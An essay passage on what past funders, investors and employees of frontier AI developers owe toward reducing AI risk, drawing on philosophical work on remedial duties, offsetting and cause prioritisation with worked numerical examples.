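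Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors who dislike a company buy its shares and press its managers to change, as Knowledge at Wharton reports. This is good advice where shares carry real power, but Anthropic's give outside investors very little. According to Anthropic's share offering, the trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they could outvote safety-minded investors even if those investors bought every ordinary share. The shares Anthropic uses to match its employees' gifts have no votes.

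*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor, who concludes that people either have faith in the founders and the trust to balance society's interests or they don't. Shareholders have one other power, the right to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profits against the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation can sue if they think its directors have failed to do this. A few rich donors could own that much, but courts are usually reluctant to overrule directors on matters of judgement.

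A better reason to keep the shares is to have more to give away later. If AI advances quickly, Anthropic's shares may rise just as safety groups need more money. This strategy is called mission hedging, and it makes sense only if there will still be time to spend the money. One participant in the discussion thought time was running out and saw no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world was destroyed first. Donors can also simply put off giving. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

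Selling hardly affects Anthropic, so the main reasons for Noor or Priya to sell are the effects on themselves. They would have a definite sum to give away, and they would no longer gain by believing that the company is safe. The second reason matters much more for Priya because she, unlike Noor, has a say in what the company releases. She can get this benefit without giving up the match. Once she is free to transfer her shares, she could give the pledged half to a charitable fund that sells donated shares on the day it receives them, and sell the rest herself.

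## What do past contributors owe now?

People who once helped a frontier developer probably owe more towards reducing the danger from AI than bystanders with the same means, even if helping was a reasonable mistake. They owe still more if they were careless or knew they were adding to the risk. They also have to act before anything goes wrong, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

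Suppose a woman digs a deep pit beside a footpath, and a man who had nothing to do with it walks past before anyone has fallen in. If a child is running towards the edge, both of them should shout. But if somebody has to guard the pit all night, it should be the woman, and she can't go home just because she has finished digging. Daniel, who helped fund an AI company in its early years, may be in her position. If so, he has to do more than stop funding the company.

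### Where the duty comes from

Philosophers call a duty like the woman's a remedial duty. One basis for it is the contribution principle, under which people are responsible for preventing or relieving severe hardship to the extent that they contributed to it. *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry 2005) describes this as a widely held view. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry applies the principle to people who made no difference. In one example, ten people separately tip waste into a river and poison Sally, who lives downstream, although any five loads would have killed her. Barry thinks each of the ten owes compensation. By the same reasoning, the company's many other donors don't release Daniel from the duty.

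Barry's co-author Gerhard Øverland gave contribution a smaller role. In *Poverty and the Moral Significance of Contribution*, he argued that if you can help someone in severe need with little sacrifice, you must do so whether or not you caused the need. In his view, contribution matters for blame, compensation and sharing the burden fairly. That fits the pit example, where what the man and the woman owe differs only once guarding the pit becomes unpleasant.

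Montero (2008), in *Global deprivation—whose duties?*, objects that causing a problem creates a special responsibility only if you broke a duty in causing it. Suppose the woman dug her pit in a fenced field and the council later moved the path. She helped to cause the danger, but on Montero's view she has no special responsibility for it unless she broke a duty by digging the pit.

David Miller thinks people can owe something even when they did nothing wrong. In an example from Miller (2008), *Global Justice and Climate Change*, a polluter pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful, but it does lasting damage. He is not to blame, but Miller thinks he must still clean up the river or compensate the victims. Complicity requires the AI developer to have done wrong, and Miller's kind of responsibility does not, so a funder who rejects the charge of complicity could still have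 something to put right.

Miller allows exceptions, and AI funders might claim two of them. The polluter may owe nothing if his waste caused the damage only very indirectly, or if the process that produced the waste also greatly benefited the wider community. Any link from the 2017 grant to a future catastrophe would depend on years of other people's decisions, and AI already does a great deal of good. But Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI because it expected the company to become extraordinarily important, so it can hardly call the link remote. The benefits would also be a poor defence if the catastrophe killed everyone who had enjoyed them.

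Early funders might also say that the models they paid for were harmless. Miller imagines ten travellers who hire one camel to carry all their luggage. The first bag causes no trouble, and the camel collapses when the ninth person adds hers. He thinks all ten share the responsibility equally, because the result was predictable and the later travellers had no choice but to load their bags. He does not extend this to people who burned fossil fuels before about 1985, because they knew little about the climate and their successors could have cut back. AI's early funders fall between the two cases, because they knew about the danger, as the travellers did, but later investors could have chosen not to invest.

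We probably can't work out each person's exact share of responsibility. Iwaki, in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, calls this the disentanglement problem and contrasts two ways of reasoning about it. In reparatory reasoning, we establish who did what and require them to make amends in proportion. Miller's remedial reasoning starts with a problem too serious to leave alone, and the question is who should deal with it. Reasons to choose someone include having contributed, having benefited, and being able to help. All three apply to Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder and an early investor in Anthropic. An engineer who left OpenAI in 2019 also contributed, but she may have little to offer beyond her knowledge.

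### What a funder could have foreseen in 2017

By early April 2017, shortly after Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, Hoffman (2017) had argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to slow down and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. A credible rival would make both companies hurry, since each would fear that the other was about to cut corners. If OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, he wrote, "its very existence makes an arms race with DeepMind more likely". OpenAI also planned to publish its results, which would help developers who cared less about safety.

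Hoffman thought it more likely that neither company's research would lead to superintelligence. In that case, he expected OpenAI to cause a different harm by drawing money, talent and much of Holden Karnofsky's time away from people working directly on the problem. He warned that even well-informed people should be very uncertain about AI and that his own opinion might change a lot.

Several readers disagreed with him. One thought that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, particularly in Asia. Another pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups before OpenAI existed. A third said that safety-minded staff had already got OpenAI to be open only when it was safe.

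Before recommending the grant, Open Philanthropy visited OpenAI and consulted its own technical advisers, several safety organisations and other AI companies. Its published case for the grant discusses the dispute about openness but not the possibility of a race. Open Philanthropy may have considered a race privately, since it wrote that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". Hoffman had also asked around, and found nobody in AI safety circles who would personally defend the founders' original conception of OpenAI as a good idea.

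So a funder in 2017 could have foreseen that a well-financed new developer might speed up a race. Hoffman did not predict that OpenAI would become more secretive, take billions of dollars from Microsoft and lose the staff who founded Anthropic. But people are usually responsible for foreseeable kinds of harm even when the details surprise them. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable.

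### Mistake, negligence and knowledge

A reasonable mistake is a judgement that turns out badly but that a careful person could have made on the same evidence. Negligence is failing to take the care that such a person would have. A knowing contributor understands that the act adds to the danger and does it anyway, perhaps for a good reason.

| Type of contribution | How the pit came about | What the contributor owes |
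|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake | She checked the map, but the map was wrong | A warning, an honest explanation and a fair amount of work to make the pit safe |
| Negligence | She never looked for a path | The same, with more of the work and an admission of fault |
| Knowing contribution | She saw the path and dug anyway | The most work, and an apology unless she can justify digging |

Some people would expect less of the woman who made a reasonable mistake. In the cart experiments, participants thought that someone who innocently enabled an injury owed the victim no more than a bystander did. Miller would disagree, since he thinks even an innocent polluter has to pay. But the two views differ less about AI, because safety-motivated supporters knew that the technology could be dangerous.

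The 2017 grant seems to fall between a reasonable mistake and negligence. Open Philanthropy consulted widely and had a coherent plan to reduce the risk, and nobody could measure in advance whether the plan would work. The main sign of negligence is that its published case for the grant, its largest in AI, did not discuss a race. Hoffman's warning came too late to affect the recommendation, but it could still have influenced how Open Philanthropy used its board seat.

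When Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, he called the new company "proliferation", so he knew he might be adding to the AI race, and he thought the benefits justified it. If he was wrong about the benefits, he owes more than a contributor who never saw the problem.

### Nobody left to compensate

Most people who create a danger can choose between preventing the harm and paying for it afterwards. Suppose guarding the pit costs the woman $100 a night, and without a guard there is a 1% chance each night of an injury costing $5,000. Leaving the pit unguarded then costs her $50 a night on average, so she saves money by going home. That may be callous, but she still compensates anyone who falls in.

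If AI caused human extinction, a past contributor could not compensate anyone, because he and everyone he had promised to compensate would be dead. Lawsuits, insurance and apologies would be useless for the same reason. Everything he owes for that risk therefore has to go towards prevention.

This gives the duty a deadline, although nobody knows when it is. A donor who plans to fulfill it in 2040 may find that the dangerous years are already over. He also can't wait to see whether the harm happens before deciding whether he owes anything, just as the woman had to guard her pit even on nights when nobody came.

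Smaller disasters, unlike extinction, would leave survivors. If an AI model shut down a country's hospitals, the people who had helped build it could owe the survivors money. A contributor might reasonably set money aside for that, but doing so would do nothing to prevent extinction.

### What they can do

Past contributors should at least stop adding to the danger. But stopping does not undo what they have already contributed, and many of them have nothing left to stop. Open Philanthropy's grant ran out years ago, and selling shares barely affects a developer.

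People who worked at a developer or sat on its board can disclose what they know. A former researcher might explain which tests her company skipped before a release. If Open Philanthropy kept written records of its yearly reviews of the OpenAI partnership, publishing them would help other funders decide whether a board seat is worth buying. Confidentiality agreements limit what people can disclose, and some information should stay secret, such as methods for training more powerful models.

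Anyone who made a developer look trustworthy has a particular reason to correct the record in public. Miles Brundage, who once led policy work at OpenAI, did this in March 2025. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his complaint that OpenAI had misdescribed how it approached the 2019 launch of GPT-2, an early language model. He thought OpenAI's new account subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. An outsider could have made the same argument, but Brundage worked at OpenAI during the launch.

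Some critics of the 2017 grant have asked for a public apology. Karnofsky was still defending the grant in 2023, and he should not apologise for a decision he thinks was right. He and Open Philanthropy could still publish a full account of what they expected, what happened and what they would now do differently. Paul Christiano has done something like this for his research on human feedback, conceding that safety researchers could have left that work to others.

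Wealthy contributors can also make amends by funding safety work, though this does little if the developer would have paid for the research anyway. Funding independent testing of the developer's models may do more.

The most direct response is to support restraint on AI development, which removes the danger instead of guarding against it. Public calls to slow down, such as those from Tallinn's institute and Moskovitz, are useful but require little sacrifice from a billionaire. Funding ways to check that companies and countries are keeping to an agreed limit would cost more and probably help more.

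### Joseph Rotblat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best-known precedent. He joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of that year he had learned that Germany had given up trying, and he left, eight months before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Security officials would not let him tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

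Leaving ended Rotblat's own contribution but did not stop the bomb. His later work looks like what a remedial duty would require. He turned to medical physics, and after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 he worked out that the bomb had produced far more fallout than the public had been told. In 1955 he signed Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear weapons. Two years later he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

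Rotblat's example shows that a former insider can do useful work for decades without revealing secrets. But his reason for joining had disappeared by the time he left, whereas many AI supporters still believe that someone more reckless will build the technology if careful people stay out. They can admire him and still think it right to stay.

Rotblat also had time. Governments signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima. The bomb left survivors, who told the world what it had done to them. People who helped build a model that could escape human control may have neither that much time nor any survivors to describe the harm.

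### Can safety funding cancel the debt?

Daniel might hope to settle the matter by offsetting, which means removing at least as much risk as his gift added. On the invented figure used for the 2017 grant, bringing AI forward by a day raises the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. If $100 million of good safety work lowers that chance by 0.01 points, offsetting a day's acceleration would cost $10 million and offsetting a week's would cost $70 million.

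Barry and Cullity (2021) studied this kind of exchange in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* describes one of their cases, in which a man wants to take his motorboat out on a river. The trip will release 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected death from cancer in the town downstream.

- He runs a machine that removes 100 units from the river. Barry and Cullity think he may go boating, because nobody downstream is in more danger than before.
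- The town has already paid him to remove 100 units. Removing them does not make his trip permissible, because he owed the town that anyway.
- He pays his neighbour Ned to cancel an equally dirty trip. Barry and Cullity think he still may not go, because he gets no credit for stopping someone else from imposing a risk.

The case of Ned is awkward for AI supporters. Most of the danger comes from what developers will do next, so most ways of reducing it involve stopping someone else, for example by passing a law or persuading a rival to test its models properly. AI has nothing quite like the machine in the river, although better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses might come close.

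Berkey thinks that Barry and Cullity are too strict about Ned. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units, the machine costs $100 to remove 100 units, and Ned would stay at home for $50. If the man spends $100 on the machine, Ned goes out as well and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 to remove 50 units, the river ends up with 1,050. The town would prefer this, but Barry and Cullity's rule forbids it. Berkey would require the man to spend at least the cost of full removal, in whatever way makes the town safest. But if no machine exists, Berkey agrees that the man may not go boating.

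On either view, it would be hard to justify funding a developer today by promising to help restrain another. Daniel's position is different because he has already taken his boat out. He is no longer asking for permission, and the people downstream want him to do whatever lowers their risk most, even if that means paying Ned.

Berkey also argues that people should not get to spend less because others neglect their duties. When few people buy carbon offsets, the cheapest ones are still available. Similarly, if most past contributors do nothing about AI risk, Daniel may still find cheap ways to reduce it, but on Berkey's view he should spend as much as he would have to if they all paid their share.

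It also matters whose risk Daniel lowers. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, describe Greg, who pollutes one town's river and cleans another's. He makes the second town safer, but it is not clear how this could justify endangering the first. Extinction risk threatens everyone, so by lowering it Daniel can at least protect the people he endangered.

But Daniel has to offset the risk from his gift soon. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) points out that a delay between the harm and the offset can increase the risk. Barry and Cullity think the delay hardly matters for greenhouse gases, which they assume stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. Someone's lifetime emissions might take six months in total from other people's lives, and offsetting each year's emissions a year late would reduce this to about four hours. The risk from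 AI may be concentrated in a much shorter period. If the danger from Daniel's gift is spread evenly over ten years and he waits five, people will already have faced half of it.

Even a perfect offset may not cancel the wrong. A friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep could later pay for an operation that makes you safer than you have ever been, but he would still have wronged you. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster distinguishes making an act permissible from making up for the blame. In his example, Jeff eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities, which prevents as much harm as his meals cause. A Kantian would say that if eating meat is wrong without the donation, it is still wrong with it. Some consequentialists would permit it if Jeff would not have donated otherwise. Foerster does not choose between these theories, but he thinks a good enough act can make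 up for the blame if Jeff does it at least partly for the animals. In his view, the donation earns Jeff no credit if he cares only about his own moral record.

Foerster does not count a good act as an offset if it was impossible without the bad one. If you have to step on someone's foot to reach and rescue five people, the rescue is your reason for stepping on it. Open Philanthropy's board seat came with the grant, so anything Karnofsky achieved there helps to justify the grant but cannot also count as an offset.

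Ordinary moral judgement is a poor guide to how much past contributors must do to make amends. In nine studies, Johnson and Ahn (2019) found that people let good acts make up for only part of a bad one, and that the size of the good act made little difference. People also cared about which act came first and whether the good act helped those whom the bad one had harmed. It is sensible to care about who is helped, but when the risk is extinction, the amount by which a contributor reduces it matters enormously.

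### Planning to offset

A contributor could also decide to offset a risk before contributing to it. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. If the profits pay for safety work that he could not otherwise afford, that work helps to justify the investment, as rescuing someone justifies stepping on another person's foot to reach them. But if he could have paid for the work anyway, he needs another reason for investing.

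Someone who sets money aside in advance to offset a risk also can't excuse the risk as a mistake, because she knows she is imposing it. And her plan may fail, because she might change her mind or lose the money, as Sam Bankman-Fried did when FTX collapsed. An investor who intends to offset the risk should therefore pay for the safety work before she buys the shares.

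## Should contribution move AI risk ahead of other causes?

Having helped a frontier developer can move AI risk ahead of causes such as global health, but only for contributors who think AI safety work does somewhat less good per dollar than the best alternative. Contributors who think it does more good should put it first anyway. If they think it does far less good, they have little reason to put it first, even if they owe something for having helped.

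### A simple model

Let *a* be the number of lives that $1 million saves in global health. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, *a* is 200. Let *s* be the number of lives that $1 million saves, on average, by making AI less likely to kill everyone. Nobody knows *s*, but suppose it is 80. Ruth, who has never had anything to do with an AI company, will save more lives by giving to global health, because *a* is greater than *s*.

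Daniel helped fund an AI company. Let *m* be the number of times stronger the claim of AI safety is on him than on Ruth. He should give to AI safety if

*m* × *s* > *a*.

If *m* is 3, the left side comes to 240, so Daniel should give to AI safety. If his gift was a reasonable mistake, *m* might be only 1.5. The left side would then be 120, and he should give to global health like Ruth. The multiplier means that Daniel has a stronger reason than Ruth to reduce a danger he helped to create, not that AI safety work saves more lives when he pays for it.

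The result depends heavily on *s*.

| Lives saved by $1 million of AI safety work | Ruth gives to | Daniel gives to, if *m* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | AI safety | AI safety |
| 80 | Global health | AI safety |
| 20 | Global health | Global health |

The figure of 8,000 follows from the earlier invented estimate for offsetting, that $100 million of good safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Many safety-motivated supporters have made AI their main cause, so they presumably believe the true figure is closer to 8,000 than to 80. Their contribution to the risk doesn't change which cause they should put first today, but it limits their freedom to switch causes later. If Ruth and Daniel both decided next year that safety research achieves less than they hoped, Ruth could move all her money to bed nets, but Daniel might not be free to do the same.

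Daniel's extra duty is limited. Once he has made up for his share of the danger, *m* goes back to 1 and he ranks causes as Ruth does. If the limit is $300,000, he gives that much of his $1 million to AI safety and the other $700,000 to global health. On average this saves 24 + 140 = 164 lives, 36 fewer than if he had given everything to global health. Most of the people who lose by this are young children who had nothing to do with his gift.

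Daniel can spare the people who need bed nets by giving more. Barry and Øverland hold that enabling a harm demands more sacrifice than allowing it, and Woollard notes that their view also applies to protecting people who are already in danger. But the view concerns what Daniel must give up himself, and does not let him take the money from a malaria charity. If he sells a holiday house and adds $300,000 to his budget, he can pay what he owes for AI and still spend the whole $1 million on bed nets.

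### Setting the ceiling

The simplest ceiling is the amount Daniel gave the company, say $300,000. This is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of the harm. A dollar presumably did more for a small developer in 2017 than it would for a rich one now, and a dollar of safety work may not offset a dollar of capabilities work.

A better ceiling would be the cost of removing the risk Daniel added. His $300,000 is a hundredth of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. If that grant brought AI forward by a day, causing 80,000 expected deaths, his gift would account for 800. He could make up for this with $100,000 if $1 million of safety work saves 8,000 lives, but would need $10 million if it saves only 80. So the less safety work achieves, the more he owes. If it achieved nothing, no sum would be enough, but paying would also be pointless.

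We could also divide the total cost of making AI acceptably safe among contributors, in proportion to what each put in. Suppose that cost is $100 billion, and that contributors have put $300 billion into frontier AI. Daniel supplied a millionth of the $300 billion, so his share of the cost is $100,000. This follows a principle that Satz (2005) finds in the philosopher Thomas Pogge's work on poverty, that we are responsible for a problem "to the extent that" we caused it.

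But most contributors will probably pay nothing. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry extends his poisoned-river example to a great many people who each dump a little waste. It would be fairest for them to share the compensation equally, but Barry doubts that one polluter owes only a minuscule fraction if nobody can collect from the others. If just one AI contributor in ten pays, Daniel's share could rise from $100,000 to as much as $1 million.

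These methods give him ceilings from $100,000 to $10 million for the same gift. He can't deal with the uncertainty by paying the highest, because with *a* at 200 and *s* at 80, every $1 million he pays unnecessarily means 120 fewer lives saved. He also has an interest in choosing the lowest. He could ask people with no stake in the answer to estimate what he owes, commit to their figure, and revise it only if he learns something new about AI or about his own part in developing it.

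### Is it enough to stop?

Daniel might reply that he stopped giving to the company years ago, so he now fully complies with his duty not to harm people, and *m* should be 1.

This would be a good reply if his gift had left no danger behind. But the woman who dug the pit can't go home while someone might still fall in. Barry thinks that if you negligently knock someone into a pool, you must make very large sacrifices to save them, larger than if you had negligently failed to warn them. The duty lasts only as long as the danger, so Daniel's duty to pay for AI safety would lapse if AI turned out to be harmless, or if governments removed the danger before he had paid.

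Supporters who promised to make a developer safer can less easily give this reply. Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, gives the example of a neighbour who agrees to water your garden while you are away. She has a negative duty not to make a promise and then break it, but once she has promised, she can comply only by watering the garden. A funder who took a board seat to make a company more careful was in a similar position. He could not take the seat and then lose interest in safety, because the work he had promised was a large part of what justified his funding.

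For anyone still adding to the danger, stopping does come first. An engineer who spends his days speeding up AI may do some good by donating a tenth of his salary to AI safety, but the donation is a poor substitute for quitting that work.

### Contributing to poverty

Daniel may have helped cause poverty too. Pogge counted 18 million deaths a year from poverty-related causes in the early 2000s, about a third of all deaths. He argues that rich countries helped keep people poor by pressing the leaders of poor countries to accept lopsided trade rules. The citizens of rich countries elect and fund the governments that do this. If Pogge is right, giving to the poor is partly compensation for harm, and the strict duty applies to both of Daniel's options.

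In *Global Justice*, Yuan draws on Pogge's argument to advise individual donors to examine their own part in the global economy and put right any particular wrongs they helped to cause. She criticizes effective altruists on this basis because, in her view, they treat extinction as humanity's overriding concern and neglect people who are suffering now from injustices that donors support.

We can add this to the model by letting *n* be the multiplier for poverty. Daniel should now give to AI safety only if

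*m* × *s* > *n* × *a*.

If *n* is 1.5, the left side is still 240 but the right side is 300, so he should give to global health after all. Ruth's reason to give to global health also becomes stronger, since she lives in a rich country too.

Some of Pogge's critics accept that rich states harm the poor but deny that every citizen therefore does. This objection is reasonable, because an ordinary voter has very little control over trade policy. But Pogge points out that whether someone seems to have caused a harm often depends on how far back we look. If we look only at the week of the drought, the neighbour who promised to water your garden merely failed to do so. If we look back to her promise, she helped to ruin the garden, because you would otherwise have asked somebody else. Similarly, Daniel looks like a bystander with $1 million to spend until we look back to his gift. Anyone who looks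 back that far to hold him responsible for AI needs a reason not to look back equally far at trade.

But the most Daniel could owe for poverty is probably much lower. By Pogge's figures, raising everyone above a poverty line of $2 a day in 2001 would have taken about 0.9% of world income, or $284 billion. Split equally among the 960 million people in high-income countries, that is about $300 each a year, or $12,000 over 40 years. Daniel could give $12,000 to global health first, then $300,000 to AI safety, and the remaining $688,000 to global health. This would pay both debts and change only the order of his giving.

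This calculation understates what he owes for poverty. It leaves out the cost of getting the money to people and any compensation for harm already done. It also treats him as an average citizen, though a rich man may have gained more from the rules and had more chances to change them. If his share were 20 times as large, he would owe $240,000 for poverty, nearly as much as for AI.

### Customers, taxpayers and index funds

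If Daniel has a strict duty because he gave a developer money, anyone who pays for a chatbot might have one too. So might taxpayers, whose governments buy AI, and people with index funds that own shares in AI companies. An argument that puts nearly everybody under a strict duty to work on AI safety is probably mistaken.

Pogge considered a similar problem with shopping. A change of fashion in a rich country can save hundreds of lives in a poor one by creating jobs, or kill hundreds of children by putting their parents out of work. It can do both at once by moving orders from one factory to another. Since shoppers cannot trace these effects, Pogge thinks they have no duty to shop in a way that avoids them. This reasoning applies less well to AI customers, because a subscription goes straight to the developer and, although its effect is tiny, we know roughly what the developer will do with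 the money.

The ceiling is a better answer, because a duty can be strict without requiring much, like the duty to repay a borrowed $10. One chatbot user built a rough model of how much a subscriber should give to AI safety groups to cancel the harm. Its average estimate was 87 cents per dollar of subscription, and its median was 6 cents. The average was much higher because the model included a small chance that the harm is large. For someone paying $20 a month, the average comes to $209 a year and the median to $14. A commenter on *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, who admitted to not having really thought about it, thought that $10 a year would be more than enough.

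Even if Ruth paid $209, she would have more than $999,000 of her $1 million left to give as she likes, so the payment would not seriously change her ranking of causes. People with index funds would owe even less, because a developer gets almost nothing when they buy existing shares. Taxpayers have little choice about paying taxes, although Barry thinks ordinary affluent people should accept some cost to make up for harm they support through their governments.

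Small contributions add up: if 100 million subscribers each owed $10 a year, they would owe $1 billion together. A developer may also depend on its subscribers far more than it did on its first donors. But asking each subscriber to calculate a separate debt would be a poor way to raise the money. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, by a paying user who decided to make such donations, says that good alignment research and policy work matter much more, and that nobody deserves criticism for not offsetting small payments. Kaufman discusses the same difficulty with carbon emissions in *Offset Norms*, and would rather people got used to spending 10% of their money or time on whatever they think helps most.

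The duty also needs a lower limit, or it would never end. The philosophers Mogensen and MacAskill argue that even going for a walk is very likely to harm someone in the very long run, because small events have unpredictable effects. Nobody can make amends for every walk. Daniel's gift was different because he chose the company, gave it a large sum, and could foresee what it would try to build.

### Why repair your own harm first?

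A consequentialist will say that *m* is always 1, because Daniel's past does not change how many people his money saves. Founders Pledge's *Climate & lifestyle* similarly concludes that, if only outcomes matter, you should give to a malaria charity when that does the most good, whether or not you have emitted carbon.

In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson compares offsetting emissions with giving to a malaria charity. Offsetting an average American's lifetime emissions might cost $6,000 and add a total of six months to seven years to other people's lives. The same $6,000 could save one or two people from malaria. Most people saved this way are young children, who would each gain more than 57 years. The malaria charity therefore does between 8 and 230 times as much good. The philosopher John Broome would still tell the American to offset, because he thinks we may not normally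 treat some people unjustly to do more good for others. In the model, this means giving *m* no upper limit until the person has offset their harm.

Stefánsson answers that offsetting does not usually compensate the people you harmed. Your emissions might contribute to a flood in one country, while your offset prevents a heatwave in another. Fixing Beatrice's bike doesn't make up for breaking Abel's window. This reply is weaker in Daniel's case, because AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction for everyone he endangered. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that fulfilling even some of our duties to particular people gives us a stronger reason to offset than to support a more effective charity. If so, Daniel's reason to fund AI safety is stronger than the American's reason to offset.

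Even for a funder who has contributed to AI risk, a much better use of the money could still take priority. Berkey (2022), in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, describes Jennifer, whose car gives off a gas that slightly raises the risk of cancer. She takes five pleasure drives through a wealthy neighbourhood, raising each resident's risk by about 0.01%. For $1,000 she could remove as much gas as she released. Berkey thinks she wronged the residents and owes them an apology. But he also thinks she should spend the $1,000 on a poorer neighbourhood with far more of the gas, or on a malaria charity, because the wealthy residents have unfair advantages even after she raised their risk.

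Many of the people Daniel endangered are well off too. If $1 million of safety work saves 80 lives on average, it lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 100 million. A prosperous Londoner could hardly complain that Daniel had saved 200 children instead. Some of those children were also among the people he endangered, and they would much rather have the bed nets. But in the rare future where his $1 million would have prevented extinction, both the Londoner and the children die because he spent it on something else. Berkey's example is therefore a good reason to keep *m* fairly low, though it does not show that *m* is 1. Tripling the claim of AI safety on Daniel is defensible, but multiplying it by 200 would sacrifice far too many of other people's children to make up for his mistake.

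Even a consequentialist might want contributors to follow a rule of repairing the harm they cause, because the rule could make the next funder more careful. In the example above, Daniel saves 36 fewer lives by following the rule, while a gift like his causes 800 deaths in expectation. If the rule prevented one such gift for every 20 people who followed it, it would save 40 lives per follower, which is more than the 36 lost. Nobody knows whether the rule would deter anyone, but a funder who expected to owe $300,000 afterwards would have a reason to examine the company more carefully before giving.

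### Four people

A major past funder has the strongest case for putting AI safety first for a time. If the funder brought AI forward by a day, removing the added risk would cost $10 million if $1 million of safety work saves 8,000 lives, and $1 billion if it saves 80. Even a billionaire might reasonably refuse to take $1 billion from global health. The funder should set aside a definite amount, preferably from money that would not otherwise have gone to charity, and publish the reasoning. Past spending on safety can count towards this amount unless the funder already owed that money for some other reason. After that, the funder can compare causes in the ordinary way.

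For a former capabilities engineer, *m* may be higher because she built part of the technology herself, but money is often the wrong way to measure what she owes. If her work brought AI forward by an hour, the expected toll is about 3,300 lives, and removing that risk where $1 million saves 80 lives would cost $42 million, which she can't pay. She can instead spend several years working on safety or on technical ways to verify an international agreement, and tell people what she knows. Her experience may make her so much more useful there than in public health that she should choose this work even if *m* is 1. If she does it full time, she has a good case for giving her donations to bed nets.

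Priya, who still does safety research at a developer, should treat her job and her donations separately. In the earlier example, her work adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk and removes 0.3. If that is right, her work already makes the people she endangers safer on balance, so she has little harm left to make up for through donations and can give to global health as freely as Ruth. But she is much less sure of those figures than the example suggests, and if she has serious doubts, she might give part of her donations to safety groups that don't depend on her employer. If she concludes that her work increases the risk on balance, she should leave her job before she thinks about donating.

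A donor can rank causes by how much good they do. If she thinks AI safety saves more lives than bed nets, she has an excellent reason to support it, whether or not she has contributed to the danger. The complicity argument gives her no reason to change her mind if she thinks bed nets save more. Her strictest duty may even be to the poor, if Thomas Pogge is right that rich countries harm them through unfair trade rules. If she pays for a chatbot, she might also give about $10 a year to an AI safety group to offset her contribution to the risk.
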